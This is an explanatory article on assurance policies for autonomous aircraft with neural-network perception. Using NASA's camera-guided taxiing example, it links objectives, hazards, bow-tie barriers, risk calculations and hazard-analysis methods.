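# Assurance policies that link objectives, hazards and mitigations in autonomous systems using machine learning

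## What is an assurance policy, and what does it connect?

An assurance policy is the record that links an autonomous system's objectives to the hazards that threaten them, the mitigations each hazard requires, the functions and components that carry out those mitigations, and the assumptions these links depend on. It also includes the criteria for deciding when there is enough assurance to put the system into service or keep it there. An autonomous system is a machine, such as an aircraft or a road vehicle, that does some or all of its work without a person directing each step. Many now contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network that interprets camera images.

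No standard defines the term "assurance policy". Engineers record the same information under other names, often across several documents that different teams maintain. A single linked record lets an engineer trace a bad flight test result to the mitigation that the test supports, then to the hazard that mitigation controls, the objective now in doubt, and finally the component that needs to change.

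### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Researchers at KBR, an engineering contractor, and NASA's Ames Research Center have for several years used the same test case, an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes the system. A camera on the wing, pointing towards the nose, films the runway. Each colour frame, 360 by 200 pixels, goes to a deep convolutional neural network (a type of network suited to images) with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the aircraft and the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the direction of the runway.

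Both estimates go to a conventional controller, which calculates a steering correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. The controller uses no machine learning, and engineers have understood this type of controller for decades. But it relies on the network's estimates, so a wrong estimate can make it steer the wrong way even when its calculation is correct.

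Asaadi and colleagues define a safety property, that the aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway, and support it with a stricter performance property, that it stays within 2 metres of the centreline. The closer the aircraft keeps to the centreline, the less likely it is to run off the edge. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) add the objective that the aircraft should not stop too often. This conflicts with the other objectives, because an aircraft can avoid leaving the runway by staying still.

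### Hazard, risk and mitigation

A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. For the taxiing aircraft, drifting past the permitted offset is a hazard because its wheels are still on the pavement but it may then run off the side, which is the harm. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines a hazard in nearly the same way, as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. It defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will occur, a definition taken from the US military safety standard.

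Aviation engineers often classify risk on a grid of severity and probability. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use one with five grades of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (minimal), and five of probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). In their version of the taxiing example, a sideways excursion starts at 4A, a medium risk, and drops to 4D, a low risk, once the protective measures are in place. The measures make an excursion less likely but don't change its severity, which stays at grade 4.

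Such a measure is a mitigation, which is a function or procedure that prevents a hazard or limits its consequences. Denney and Pai list five for the aircraft. Runtime monitoring, a failover for the controller, redundancy and a failover for the perception function are meant to keep the aircraft within its offset. Emergency braking is used only after the aircraft has exceeded that offset. Engineers usually draw the chain from causes through hazard to harm as a bow-tie diagram, with each mitigation as a barrier across the path.

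These judgements all hold only for particular conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. It can be wide for taxiing, and *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists fair weather, low visibility, night, rain and crosswinds. Denney and Pai work through one narrow case, a taxi at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind. A probability from that case may be badly wrong for a dry runway at noon.

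### One entry in the policy

The entry below applies these terms to the perception failover in Denney and Pai's example. The numbers are theirs and are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | At most one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations |
| Hazard | The aircraft exceeds its permitted offset from the centreline |
| Required mitigation | Perception failover: disengage the neural network once the position deviation passes a set distance or duration |
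| Responsible function and component | The disengagement function, and the onboard unit to which designers allocate it |
| Assumption | The flight tests represent real operations in the stated conditions; the chance of hidden runway markings is 5% |
| Evidence | 32 flight tests of the failover, of which 8 failed |
| Criterion for sufficiency | No more than 2 failed disengagements in 10 taxi operations in the stated conditions |

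A failover that fails in a quarter of its tests cannot by itself keep excursions to one in a million, so its entry in the table makes sense only alongside the entries for the other four mitigations. The criterion's ten taxi operations can give an early warning that the failover performs worse than its designers supposed, but they are far too few to demonstrate a one-in-a-million rate. The criterion tests the mitigation, so a further argument is needed to link the result to the objective.

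The component field has the least detail because the example describes only functions. A real project would name the computer and the software item, because an engineer who wants to change either one has to know which hazards depend on it.

### Assurance, evidence and argument

Asaadi and colleagues define assurance as providing justified confidence that a component, system or service has the properties in question. Kapusta and colleagues define it as the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. The first definition describes an activity, and the second describes its result. Under both, confidence held without reasons is not assurance, even if it proves correct.

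The reasons rest on evidence. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the sources of evidence as the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis, which means mathematical proof about a model of the system. An argument is needed to explain what the evidence shows. Eight failures in 32 tests might be unacceptable or well within tolerance, depending on what the failover has to achieve and what else protects the aircraft. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a stated context. When the claims concern safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024) reports that a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil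 platform, and that many safety-critical industries now use them, including defence, medicine, transport and nuclear power.

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the goal above it breaks down into smaller goals. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications appear beside the elements they qualify. In a finished diagram, every branch runs from the top goal to a solution.

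For the taxiing aircraft, the top goal might be that the risk of a sideways excursion is acceptable, with the wet runway at dusk as its context. The strategy would be to take each cause of an offset violation in turn. For the cause "hidden runway markings", the goal would be that the perception failover works often enough. A solution citing the 32 flight tests would support that goal, with the assumption that the tests resemble real operations recorded beside it. A critic can then object to a particular claim, step or test. However, the notation does not check that the reasoning is sound, and a tidy diagram can still start from a conclusion that its makers already hold.

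### The nearest equivalents

The assurance plan in the US defence framework is the closest in name to an assurance policy. Kapusta and colleagues describe it as the document that sets out the technical and management approach for establishing assurance and building the case for it. Developers start it early, with objectives, resources and a timetable. They then add the assurance activities and who is responsible for each, and finally the procedures for keeping the system assured in service, which cover monitoring, retraining, incidents and reassessment. The plan organises this work, but many hazards emerge only during the assessments it schedules and, by design, the framework leaves each project to set acceptable levels of performance and risk. An assurance policy has to state those levels for each hazard.

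In a certification plan, an applicant tells the regulator which rules apply to a design and how the applicant proposes to show compliance with each. Denney and colleagues list certification plans among the artefacts that support assurance, alongside plans for development, testing and operations. The rules in a certification plan may not match the hazards in an assurance policy. A rule may require something that addresses no hazard on the particular aircraft, and there may be no rule for a hazard specific to neural networks.

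The hazard log is narrower and more concrete. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022), the manual for a software tool for building assurance cases, describes a log where users enter the hazardous activity, system state, environmental condition and hazard, and can allocate the hazard. A separate specification holds the system's functions and their allocation to components, and the tool also has logs for requirements and evidence. Together, if the links between them are intact, these logs hold most of what an assurance policy needs. A hazard log alone records what could go wrong but gives no reason to believe that the protection is adequate.

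The policy overlaps most with the assurance case. Denney describes a safety case as an authoritative record that people have identified and understood the risks and have put mechanisms in place to reduce them, and on that description the two are hard to tell apart. They differ mainly in purpose. The policy sets out what has to be true of the system and who or what makes it true, while the assurance case is the argument that it is true. A reader could agree with everything the taxiing entry lists as necessary for the aircraft and still find the argument from 32 tests unconvincing.

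In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney calls the safety case "an active document you use to govern your activities" and argues against some developers' habit of writing it to get approval and then forgetting it. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Asaadi, Denney, Menzies and colleagues, 2020) extends the same idea to systems with learned components, whose assurance must be kept up to date while they operate.

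### Why learned components strain the usual method

Engineers usually develop aircraft software from the top down. They write requirements for the system, refine them into requirements for each piece of software, and keep refining until a reviewer can check a few lines of code against the requirement they implement. NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* describes this as a well-established but expensive path to certification, with the software standard DO-178C as its example, and describes the existence of any such path for systems that use AI as doubtful. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They still find that existing standards may not be adequate.

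Engineers can refine the requirements only as far as the network. They can require that the estimate of cross-track error be accurate to within some distance, but no one can write the next level of requirements, the rules for turning a runway image into a distance in metres, because nobody knows them. Training has spread those rules over two million parameters, and a reviewer has no written requirement to check the parameters against. Exhaustive testing is also impractical, because a single frame contains 216,000 values. Sometimes the higher-level objectives are vague too. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that people give autonomous systems objectives they can define only in part, such as driving from York to London, and that decisions about the details then pass from the human to the machine.

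A learned component can also be wrong when nothing has broken. Traditional safety analysis looks for faults such as a failed sensor or a programming error, but a neural network can run exactly as its developers built it, on sound hardware, and still return a position several metres off. Paul and colleagues therefore trace failure conditions in their runway system to "both faulty and expected behavior". Asaadi and colleagues point out that an aircraft may also break its 2-metre limit when the network estimates its position accurately, because the network is only one part of a moving system. The network's accuracy is therefore not enough to establish whether the aircraft is safe.

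A network can also fail on inputs unlike its training data. Asaadi and colleagues tested the taxiing system in a flight simulator, using networks of the same design trained on different conditions. One was trained on clear mornings and clear afternoons. In an overcast test at 12:15 pm, its estimates identified only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft had gone beyond the 2-metre limit. It was right in every case where the aircraft was inside the limit, so it would have scored perfectly in a test of normal taxiing alone.

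Cloud alone cannot explain the missed violations. The same network caught only 20% of violations in a clear test at 11:45 am, which looks like the conditions it had trained on. A second network, trained only on clear and overcast afternoons, caught between 85% and 95% in three morning tests. Labels such as "clear" and "morning" are natural ones for an operational design domain, but here they did not reliably predict where a network would work. Larger changes in conditions degrade performance, as expected. In the data that Paul and colleagues report, the squared error of a network trained on afternoon images grew about twentyfold at night.

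A policy for such a system therefore needs mitigations outside the network. Asaadi and colleagues had shown earlier that the taxiing network was susceptible to outlier images. When they later modeled the whole system, they added a runtime monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data, so that the system model would give less weight to images the monitor flagged. In an assurance policy, that monitor becomes a required mitigation with its own evidence, assumptions and criterion for sufficiency.

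## Which objectives does the policy set, and how are hazards derived from them?

The policy sets separate objectives for safety, performance and the mission, because a design change that helps with one can make another worse. For the taxiing aircraft, the safety objective is to stay on the runway, the performance objective is to keep near the centreline, and the mission objective is not to stop too often. Asaadi and colleagues set the performance limit at 2 metres from the centreline and the safety limit at half the width of the runway. On a runway 30 metres wide, an aircraft 3 metres off centre has missed its performance objective but is still about 12 metres from the nearest edge.

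The wording of an objective determines which hazards engineers look for. Asaadi and colleagues limit their safety objective to excursions off the sides of the runway and treat obstacles separately. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, which describes the same system, also counts running off either end as an excursion. Engineers who worked only from the narrower objective would have no reason to list stopping too late at the end of the runway as a hazard.

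Objectives for the network come from objectives for the aircraft. *Towards Quantification* starts with the requirement that the aircraft follow the centreline, refines it into a limit on the sideways offset, and refines that limit into the accuracy required of the network as a sensor. Safety remains mainly an objective for the whole aircraft, because a position estimate cannot hurt anyone until a controller acts on it. The network's own objectives are therefore accuracy and reliability.

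### Where the objectives conflict, and who decides

Staying near the centreline supports safety by giving the system time to react. Asaadi and colleagues forecast the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. They based that figure on how long the aircraft, at maximum taxi speed, would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line. A looser performance limit would leave less time.

The mission objective conflicts with safety whenever the system's estimate of the aircraft's position is uncertain. Stopping is the cautious response, but an aircraft that stops at every doubtful image blocks the runway. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a camera-guided taxiing system from the aerospace company Collins that has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also gives the network time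 to improve its estimate and the independent position monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Some conflict remains because a slow aircraft also occupies the runway for longer.

Denney and Pai describe similar pressure on a system in service. To get more aircraft through in good weather, an operator might wait longer before disengaging the network, or allow a larger offset. If the runway then handles more traffic without an accident, people may not notice that the risk of an excursion has risen.

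In the taxiing project, the industry partners made many of these choices. They got the performance objectives from working professional pilots and used engineering judgement to set the level of doubt at which the aircraft stops. That is reasonable for a research aircraft, but it leaves the developers largely in charge of how to balance safety and usefulness. The approach in *The Safety of Autonomy*, from the University of York, is broader because it includes a separate process for social acceptability, in which ethical questions about benefits, harms and fairness influence what counts as acceptably safe.

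### NASA's framework for safety and mission success

*Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more formal division of responsibility for space missions, in which the acquiring organisation states what it needs, and the provider chooses a design and argues that the design meets those needs. One reason for the proposal was that NASA had begun to buy launches from companies such as SpaceX without overseeing the design of their rockets. NASA could no longer rely on reviewing each step of development, but it could specify how reliable a launch must be and how much risk to people it would accept.

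The framework separates fundamental objectives from means objectives. Fundamental objectives are what stakeholders care about, which is achieving the mission's technical goals and protecting the people, property and environment it puts at risk. Means objectives, such as tolerating a failure or complying with a quality standard, matter only as far as they support the fundamental ones. For the taxiing aircraft, staying on the runway and completing the taxi are fundamental objectives, and the 2-metre limit is a means objective. A provider could replace that limit with one that tightens as speed increases, for example, after showing that the new limit keeps the aircraft on the runway at least as well.

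Fundamental objectives have minimum tolerable levels. One example in the framework is to collect 10 kilograms of lunar soil and return it to Earth with a 90% probability of success. Some safety minimums come from outside NASA. US launch rules limit the risk of death to one in a million per launch for any individual member of the public, and to one in 100,000 for any individual among neighbouring operations personnel. For nuclear missions, a presidential direction limits the probability of an accident to one in 100 if it would cause radiation exposures between 25 millirem and 5 rem, and to one in 100,000 if it would cause exposures above 25 rem. A minimum can also be a comparison, such as being at least as safe as the Space Shuttle was at the end of its operational life. Dezfuli and colleagues reject a single minimum for all missions because the risk worth taking depends on what the mission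 could achieve.

Beyond meeting the minimum, the mission must be as safe as reasonably practicable, which means that the provider keeps looking for safety improvements and gives safety priority in decisions, within practical limits. Together, these requirements would settle much of the conflict over stopping in the taxiing aircraft example. A design that halted constantly would fall below the minimum for mission success, and one that never halted would probably fall below the minimum for safety. The provider would have to justify choosing anything less than the safest practicable design among those that met both minimums.

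An explicit risk posture records the acceptable levels for both safety and mission success. NASA guidance (2025) requires a risk posture for each program and project, along with an assurance case, developed over the project's life, that the project is keeping to its posture. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024) describes the wider aim as keeping an organisation's risk profile aligned with its objectives and within its risk posture. In January 2023, NASA announced that it had cancelled its procedural requirements for probabilistic risk assessment, and described the move as consistent with a more objectives-driven policy.

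This freedom makes more work for both the provider and the acquirer. With prescriptive rules, a reviewer can check whether a system complies, and a compliant system is presumed safe enough. Under the NASA framework, the provider has to show that a possibly untried solution works, and the acquirer needs enough expertise to judge it. The acquirer can still require a particular safeguard, such as a launch abort system, but Dezfuli and colleagues advise doing so sparingly. When no design can satisfy all the objectives and constraints, the acquirer has to relax at least one of them.

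### Turning an objective into a number or a grade

No one can guarantee that an aircraft will never leave the runway, so engineers set a limit on how often it may happen, called the target level of safety. In Denney and Pai's example, the limit is one sideways excursion per million taxi operations. Engineers can convert this to hours by multiplying the number of operations by the average length of a taxi. If the average taxi lasts six minutes, one excursion per million taxis equals one per 100,000 hours of taxiing.

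Applying the target to particular conditions takes more care. Denney and Pai suppose that 10% of taxis take place in their example conditions, on a wet runway at dusk. That is 100,000 in every million taxis, so they set the limit for these conditions at one excursion in 100,000. But this uses up the whole allowance of one excursion per million taxis and leaves none for the other 90%. An engineer who gave ten equally common sets of conditions the same limit would permit ten excursions per million. The policy therefore needs to record how much of the allowance each set of conditions receives.

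A risk matrix rates risk more coarsely, in bands such as low or medium, and its factors vary between industries. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA, note that carmakers combine severity with how often people are exposed to the situation and how easily they can control it. A band does not settle whether a risk is acceptable. Denney and Pai point out that either the medium risk before mitigation or the low risk after it could plausibly meet the target for the taxiing aircraft, and they assume that the low one is the approved baseline.

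In aircraft certification, engineers first classify each failure condition by severity: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. The class sets how rare the failure must be. For a catastrophic failure on a large airliner, the usual figure is less than one in a billion per flight hour. The class also sets the design assurance level, which runs from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no safety effect. The level determines how strictly developers must work, including how thoroughly they test the software and how much independent checking it needs. Even level A does not give a measured probability that the software will fail.

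The level exists partly because nobody has a good way to measure that probability. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate, but conventional software fails because of design mistakes. Yu and colleagues, citing the aviation software standard DO-178C, note that engineers often consider such failure rates impossible to quantify. A learned component's performance is statistical, so it does make sense to give it a probability of failure. But many of the expected hazards come from inputs that nobody considered during training, and test results are little help in estimating how often those inputs will appear.

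Severity also depends heavily on the setting. Denney and Pai give a sideways excursion their second-mildest grade, while Paul and colleagues class lost or incorrect steering after touchdown as catastrophic. In both cases the aircraft may run off the side of a runway, but Denney and Pai's aircraft is uncrewed and taxiing at 25 knots, while one that has just landed is likely to be moving much faster and may have people aboard.

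### The runway-alignment system and its failure conditions

Paul and colleagues assumed their hypothetical runway-alignment system was a level A application so they could test their safety arguments on a demanding case. They suggest that such a system might serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, film the runway after touchdown. Each camera sends its images to its own perception unit, where a filter blocks images unlike the training data and a neural network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A flight management system uses the estimates from all three units to work out steering corrections and sends commands to the autopilot. Only one of the system's two versions has a person who can override the autopilot.

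The team identified hazards with a functional hazard assessment, following the aviation guideline ARP 4761. In this method, engineers list the system's functions, including anything it provides to or receives from other systems. For each function, they consider what would happen if it stopped or if it went wrong without anyone noticing. They repeat this for every phase of flight, because a failure that is harmless at the gate may be fatal during landing. Each entry describes the effect on the aircraft, crew and occupants, including whether the crew would get a warning and how they could respond. The engineers then assign and justify a severity, set the minimum design assurance level and choose a verification method.

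Paul and colleagues list six failure conditions, at three levels of the system.

| Part of the system | Failure condition | Effect | Severity | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Aircraft loses the ability to land safely | Catastrophic | A |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | Aircraft loses the ability to land safely | Catastrophic | A |
| Perception units | Loss of correction data from all three units | Flight management system may be unable to determine the aircraft's alignment | Catastrophic | A |
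| Perception units | Hazardously misleading correction data from the units combined | Flight management system may choose the wrong path | Catastrophic | A |
| Neural network | Robustness failure, when training did not cover common noise or distortion | Network gives incorrect corrections | None given | None given |
| Neural network | Unfamiliar input, for example after a sensor update | Filter blocks the image and the network gives no output | None given | None given |

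A robustness failure can lead to incorrect steering. If an image is slightly tilted or noisy in a way the training data did not cover, the network may misjudge the aircraft's position. The flight management system may then receive misleading data and steer the aircraft towards the edge of the runway. Unfamiliar input can instead lead to loss of steering. After a camera update, for example, the filter may reject every image, leaving the flight management system with no corrections.

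The filter therefore protects against wrong estimates by sometimes giving no estimate. This is usually a good tradeoff for an aircraft taxiing at low speed, because the aircraft can stop. It helps less just after touchdown, when losing steering and steering incorrectly are both catastrophic, although missing data is easier to notice than wrong data.

Having three units protects well against a broken camera, since the other two can still supply data. It protects less well against a weakness in the network, because low sun or worn markings could mislead all three units at once if they use the same trained network. Yu and colleagues call this a common mode error. A requirement for the flight management system to announce disagreement between the units would not help if all three agreed on the wrong position. The simulator images for the example network came from a single camera on the right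 wing, so they cannot show how often all three views would fail together.

This also makes it hard to assign a severity to the two network failures. A wrong estimate from one unit may do no harm if the flight management system relies on the other two, but the same error in all three could be catastrophic. Engineers would have to decide how independent the units are before assigning a severity. The catastrophic conditions higher up suggest that the network needs strict development, but the assessment does not give it a level.

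### Starting from control actions

Functional hazard assessment starts from a list of functions, so engineers using it can overlook accidents in which each part works as intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, starts from how the parts of a system control one another. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes its four steps. Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe, and finally they work out scenarios in which those actions, or other failures in the loop, could cause a loss.

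The taxiing aircraft's emergency brake, for example, could create a hazard in four ways. The system might fail to brake after the aircraft exceeds its offset limit, or brake when nothing is wrong and leave the aircraft stationary on a busy runway. It might also brake too late or release the brake too soon. A functional hazard assessment would probably include missing and unwanted braking, but engineers are more likely to overlook the timing errors because the brake itself works in both cases.

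The analysis also covers a controller's model of the process it controls, so it would include cases where the taxiing controller steers the wrong way because the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong.

Controllers can be people as well as machines. At the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, Crombie and Byrne studied a system that uses two language-processing models to find risks in managers' weekly reports. One hazard was that managers would leave bad news out of the reports, so the models would never receive it. The analysts' remedy was to have the chief engineer's office tell managers to emphasise negative items. Anyone assessing only the software's functions would be unlikely to find this hazard.

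Crombie and Byrne identified 69 loss scenarios linked to unsafe control actions and another 86 with other causes, such as a command that the system receives but never carries out. The totals are a poor measure of thoroughness, because 39 of the scenarios came from postulating three for each of the system's 13 control structures. The results also depend on where analysts draw the boundary. In a second study, of a system for finding faint objects in infrared images, Crombie and Byrne concentrated on technical faults and paid less attention to how people would develop the system, so the analysis was less likely to reveal management problems like the one with the weekly reports.

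### Starting from scenarios and decisions

The York approach starts with the setting in which the system will work. *The Safety of Autonomy* gives the example of a humanoid robot, which may be physically the same in a factory and a retirement home but pose different hazards in each. Many autonomous systems work in settings so complex that the York researchers think they can realistically identify hazards only one scenario at a time. For the taxiing aircraft, one scenario might be a wet runway at dusk with another aircraft about to land.

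The York researchers then analyse the system's understanding of the world separately from its decisions. For its understanding, engineers look for how poor weather, limited sensors or the learned model could produce a false picture. For its decisions, they assume the picture is perfect and look for choices that would still be undesirable. For example, the taxiing aircraft might have its exact position and still decide to stop in the path of the landing aircraft, which more accurate position estimates would not prevent. All six conditions in the FAA report concern data or steering that is missing or wrong, so none describes a bad decision based on correct data.

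The choice of method matters for the version of the runway-alignment system with a human override. Yu and colleagues warn that when people and automation share control, the handover itself creates hazards. A pilot might take over too late, or might not realise that the system has lost track of the runway. The six failure conditions include neither problem. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the pilot would be one of the controllers, so engineers would have to consider a late or missing override. Engineers following the York approach would find the same problem if one of their scenarios included a handover, but could easily miss it otherwise.

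Functional hazard assessment leads directly to the severity and design assurance level that certification requires, whereas engineers using either of the other methods would have to classify their results separately. A practical way to combine the methods would be to choose operating scenarios first, examine the control actions and decisions in each, and then add the failures found to the functional hazard assessment. York's researchers likewise intend their approach to supplement established safety methods.

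### Why the hazard list stays open

Even a combination of methods cannot show that engineers have found every hazard. A functional hazard assessment covers only the functions that people have listed, and analyses of control loops and operating scenarios have the same limit. If no one thinks of an aircraft landing behind the one that is taxiing, even a careful analysis of all the other scenarios will not reveal the danger. *The Safety of Autonomy* names the sufficiency of the scenarios as a concern.

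Paul and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified every failure condition of a non-deterministic system operating in the real world. They expect a learned component's operating conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so the network could always misread an ordinary image that it was not trained on. This is a serious difficulty for their safety argument, which relies on engineers identifying and mitigating every potential failure condition of the component.

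Engineers traditionally identify hazards by brainstorming and by drawing on experience with similar systems, but Yu and colleagues point out that systems using AI are often too new for much experience to exist. They recommend analysing each system systematically before it enters service and continuing to look for hazards afterwards.

A policy can still allow for hazards that no one has found. One example criterion in NASA's framework is adequate confidence that the system will meet its minimum levels after accounting for all hazards, "including those not yet identified". For the taxiing aircraft, this means keeping the combined risk from known hazards far enough below the target of one excursion per million taxis to allow for unknown ones. Engineers have to judge how large this margin should be, because they cannot measure the risk from hazards they have not found.

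## How are mitigations chosen, and how much must each one reduce risk?

Engineers propose a design, estimate how likely each harm would be with that design, and revise it if the estimate exceeds the target. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, call this "hypothesise and test". They note that regulators' guidance lists eleven principles of fail-safe aircraft design, including backup systems, warnings and error tolerance, and that a design usually needs to combine at least two of them. To estimate how likely each harm is, engineers need a model that shows each route from a cause to a harm and the mitigations along it.

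### The bow-tie model

A bow-tie diagram has a single "top event" at its centre, when the system loses control of a previously safe situation. The causes, called threats, are on the left, and the consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers, drawn between the threats and the top event, make the top event less likely. Recovery barriers, drawn between the top event and the consequences, make the harm less likely or less severe.

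*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes the bow-tie diagram as a fault tree joined to an event tree. The fault tree, on the left, traces an event back to its causes, and the event tree, on the right, traces its possible outcomes. A failure gets past a barrier only if the barrier also fails.

In the taxiing example, the top event is that the aircraft exceeds its permitted offset, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway. Denney and Pai draw two of the many possible threats: a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centreline, and hidden runway markings. The prevention barriers are runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover. Emergency braking is the only recovery barrier, so it is the only one in the example that helps once the aircraft has exceeded the offset.

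A barrier that protects against one threat may not protect against another. The perception failover disengages the neural network, which helps when the network cannot detect the markings, but it would not help if the controller steered wrongly despite correct estimates from the network.

In *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, Denney, Pai and Johnson use "hazard" for a normal activity that people have under control, such as flying a drone near an airport, and "top event" for the loss of that control. The taxiing policy uses "hazard" for what they call the top event. They also describe escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a barrier, such as electromagnetic interference. Dirt on the taxiing aircraft's camera would be an escalation factor for any barrier that uses the camera's images.

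### From one diagram to a safety architecture

A bow-tie covers one top event in one set of circumstances, so a real system needs many. Denney, Pai and Whiteside's *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* describes the diagrams for a NASA operation in which small drones flew out of their pilots' sight over sparsely populated land. In one diagram, the top event was a crewed aircraft entering the drones' airspace, and one consequence was a loss of safe separation. In another, the intrusion was a threat, the loss of separation was the top event, and a mid-air collision was a consequence. Both diagrams placed the same three barriers between the intrusion and the loss of separation: avoidance manoeuvres, an independent way to abort the flight, and emergency procedures.

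An engineer who changes one of these barriers in the first diagram may forget to change it in the second. The NASA team therefore kept a single list of events and barriers, and treated each bow-tie as a view of one underlying model, called the safety architecture. This model also shows how much depends on each barrier. For example, ground-based radar surveillance protected against several threats across the drone diagrams, so a radar fault would have weakened the protection on several paths at once. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the flights based on the safety case that contained these diagrams.

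The architecture is also layered. Each barrier is a small system made up of controls, and engineers can draw further bow-ties to show how it might fail.

### Calculating the risk

A bow-tie is qualitative until engineers add values for risk, as *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) points out. They need the probability of each threat and the integrity of each barrier. Integrity is the probability that a barrier works when needed, under the stated conditions. It differs from reliability because it counts only the failures that matter for safety. For example, a brake that comes on when it isn't needed is unreliable, but this doesn't lower its integrity as a barrier against runway excursions.

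On a single path, the probability of the consequence is the probability of the threat multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails:

P(consequence) = P(threat) × (1 − integrity of barrier 1) × (1 − integrity of barrier 2) × …

As an invented example, suppose that a threat occurs in 5% of taxis, two prevention barriers have integrities of 0.9 and 0.99, and a recovery barrier has an integrity of 0.95. The threat gets past both prevention barriers in 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 of taxis, or 50 in a million. The recovery barrier then fails in 5% of those cases, which leaves 2.5 excursions per million taxis.

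If the target is one per million, the recovery barrier can fail in at most one of the 50 cases that reach it, so its integrity must be at least 0.98. Engineers set the requirement for each barrier by working back along the path from the target. Early in a project, this integrity is a design target, and later, tests have to confirm it.

Raising the first prevention barrier's probability of success from 0.9 to 0.96 would have the same effect as the improvement to the recovery barrier, because both changes cut a barrier's failure probability to two-fifths of its earlier value. Raising a poor barrier from 0.75 to 0.875 halves the risk on its path, as does raising a good one from 0.98 to 0.99, but improving the poor barrier may cost far less.

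When two paths lead to the same event, engineers combine them by inclusion and exclusion: they add the two probabilities and subtract the probability that both occur, to avoid counting the same taxi twice. The same principle extends to more paths. If two independent threats each occur in 5% of taxis, at least one is present in 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025, or 9.75%, of taxis. The subtraction hardly matters once barriers have made the probabilities small. If a second threat also reached the top event 50 times in a million, the combined figure would be almost exactly 100 in a million, and the recovery barrier would need an integrity of 0.99 instead of 0.98. A barrier that is adequate for one threat can thus become inadequate when engineers discover another.

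### What the taxiing figures require

Denney and Pai give each of their two threats a probability of 0.05. They give the perception failover an integrity of 0.75, the proportion of its flight tests that succeeded. Hidden markings therefore occur and the failover fails to handle them in 1.25% of taxis (0.05 × 0.25). To limit excursions on that path to one per million taxis, its remaining barriers would together have to fail no more than once in 12,500 demands.

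For the whole diagram, Denney and Pai calculate about 16 excursions per million taxis on a wet runway at dusk. If a tenth of all taxis took place in those conditions, those conditions would produce 1.6 excursions per million taxis overall, more than the target allows for all conditions combined. This suggests that the baseline they assume to be acceptable would need stronger barriers. The low risk grade of 4D does not reveal the problem because the grade covers a range of probabilities.

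### Grades in place of probabilities

Some methods grade each mitigation instead of using probabilities. One is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which an international group of aviation authorities wrote for drones. Its first version ranks the risk to people on the ground from 1 to 10 and gives each mitigation a correction between −4 and 1. An operation that starts at 7, with two mitigations worth −2 and −1, ends at 4. The size of each correction depends on both the safety the mitigation is supposed to provide and the strength of the proof that it does.

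This is quick to use, but Denney, Pai and Johnson object to the arithmetic because the classes rank risks without establishing how far apart they are. A step from 7 to 6 may reduce risk by more or less than a step from 5 to 4. They also found no evidence that one point of correction equals one class of risk, so two operations could end up in the same class with very different chances of killing someone.

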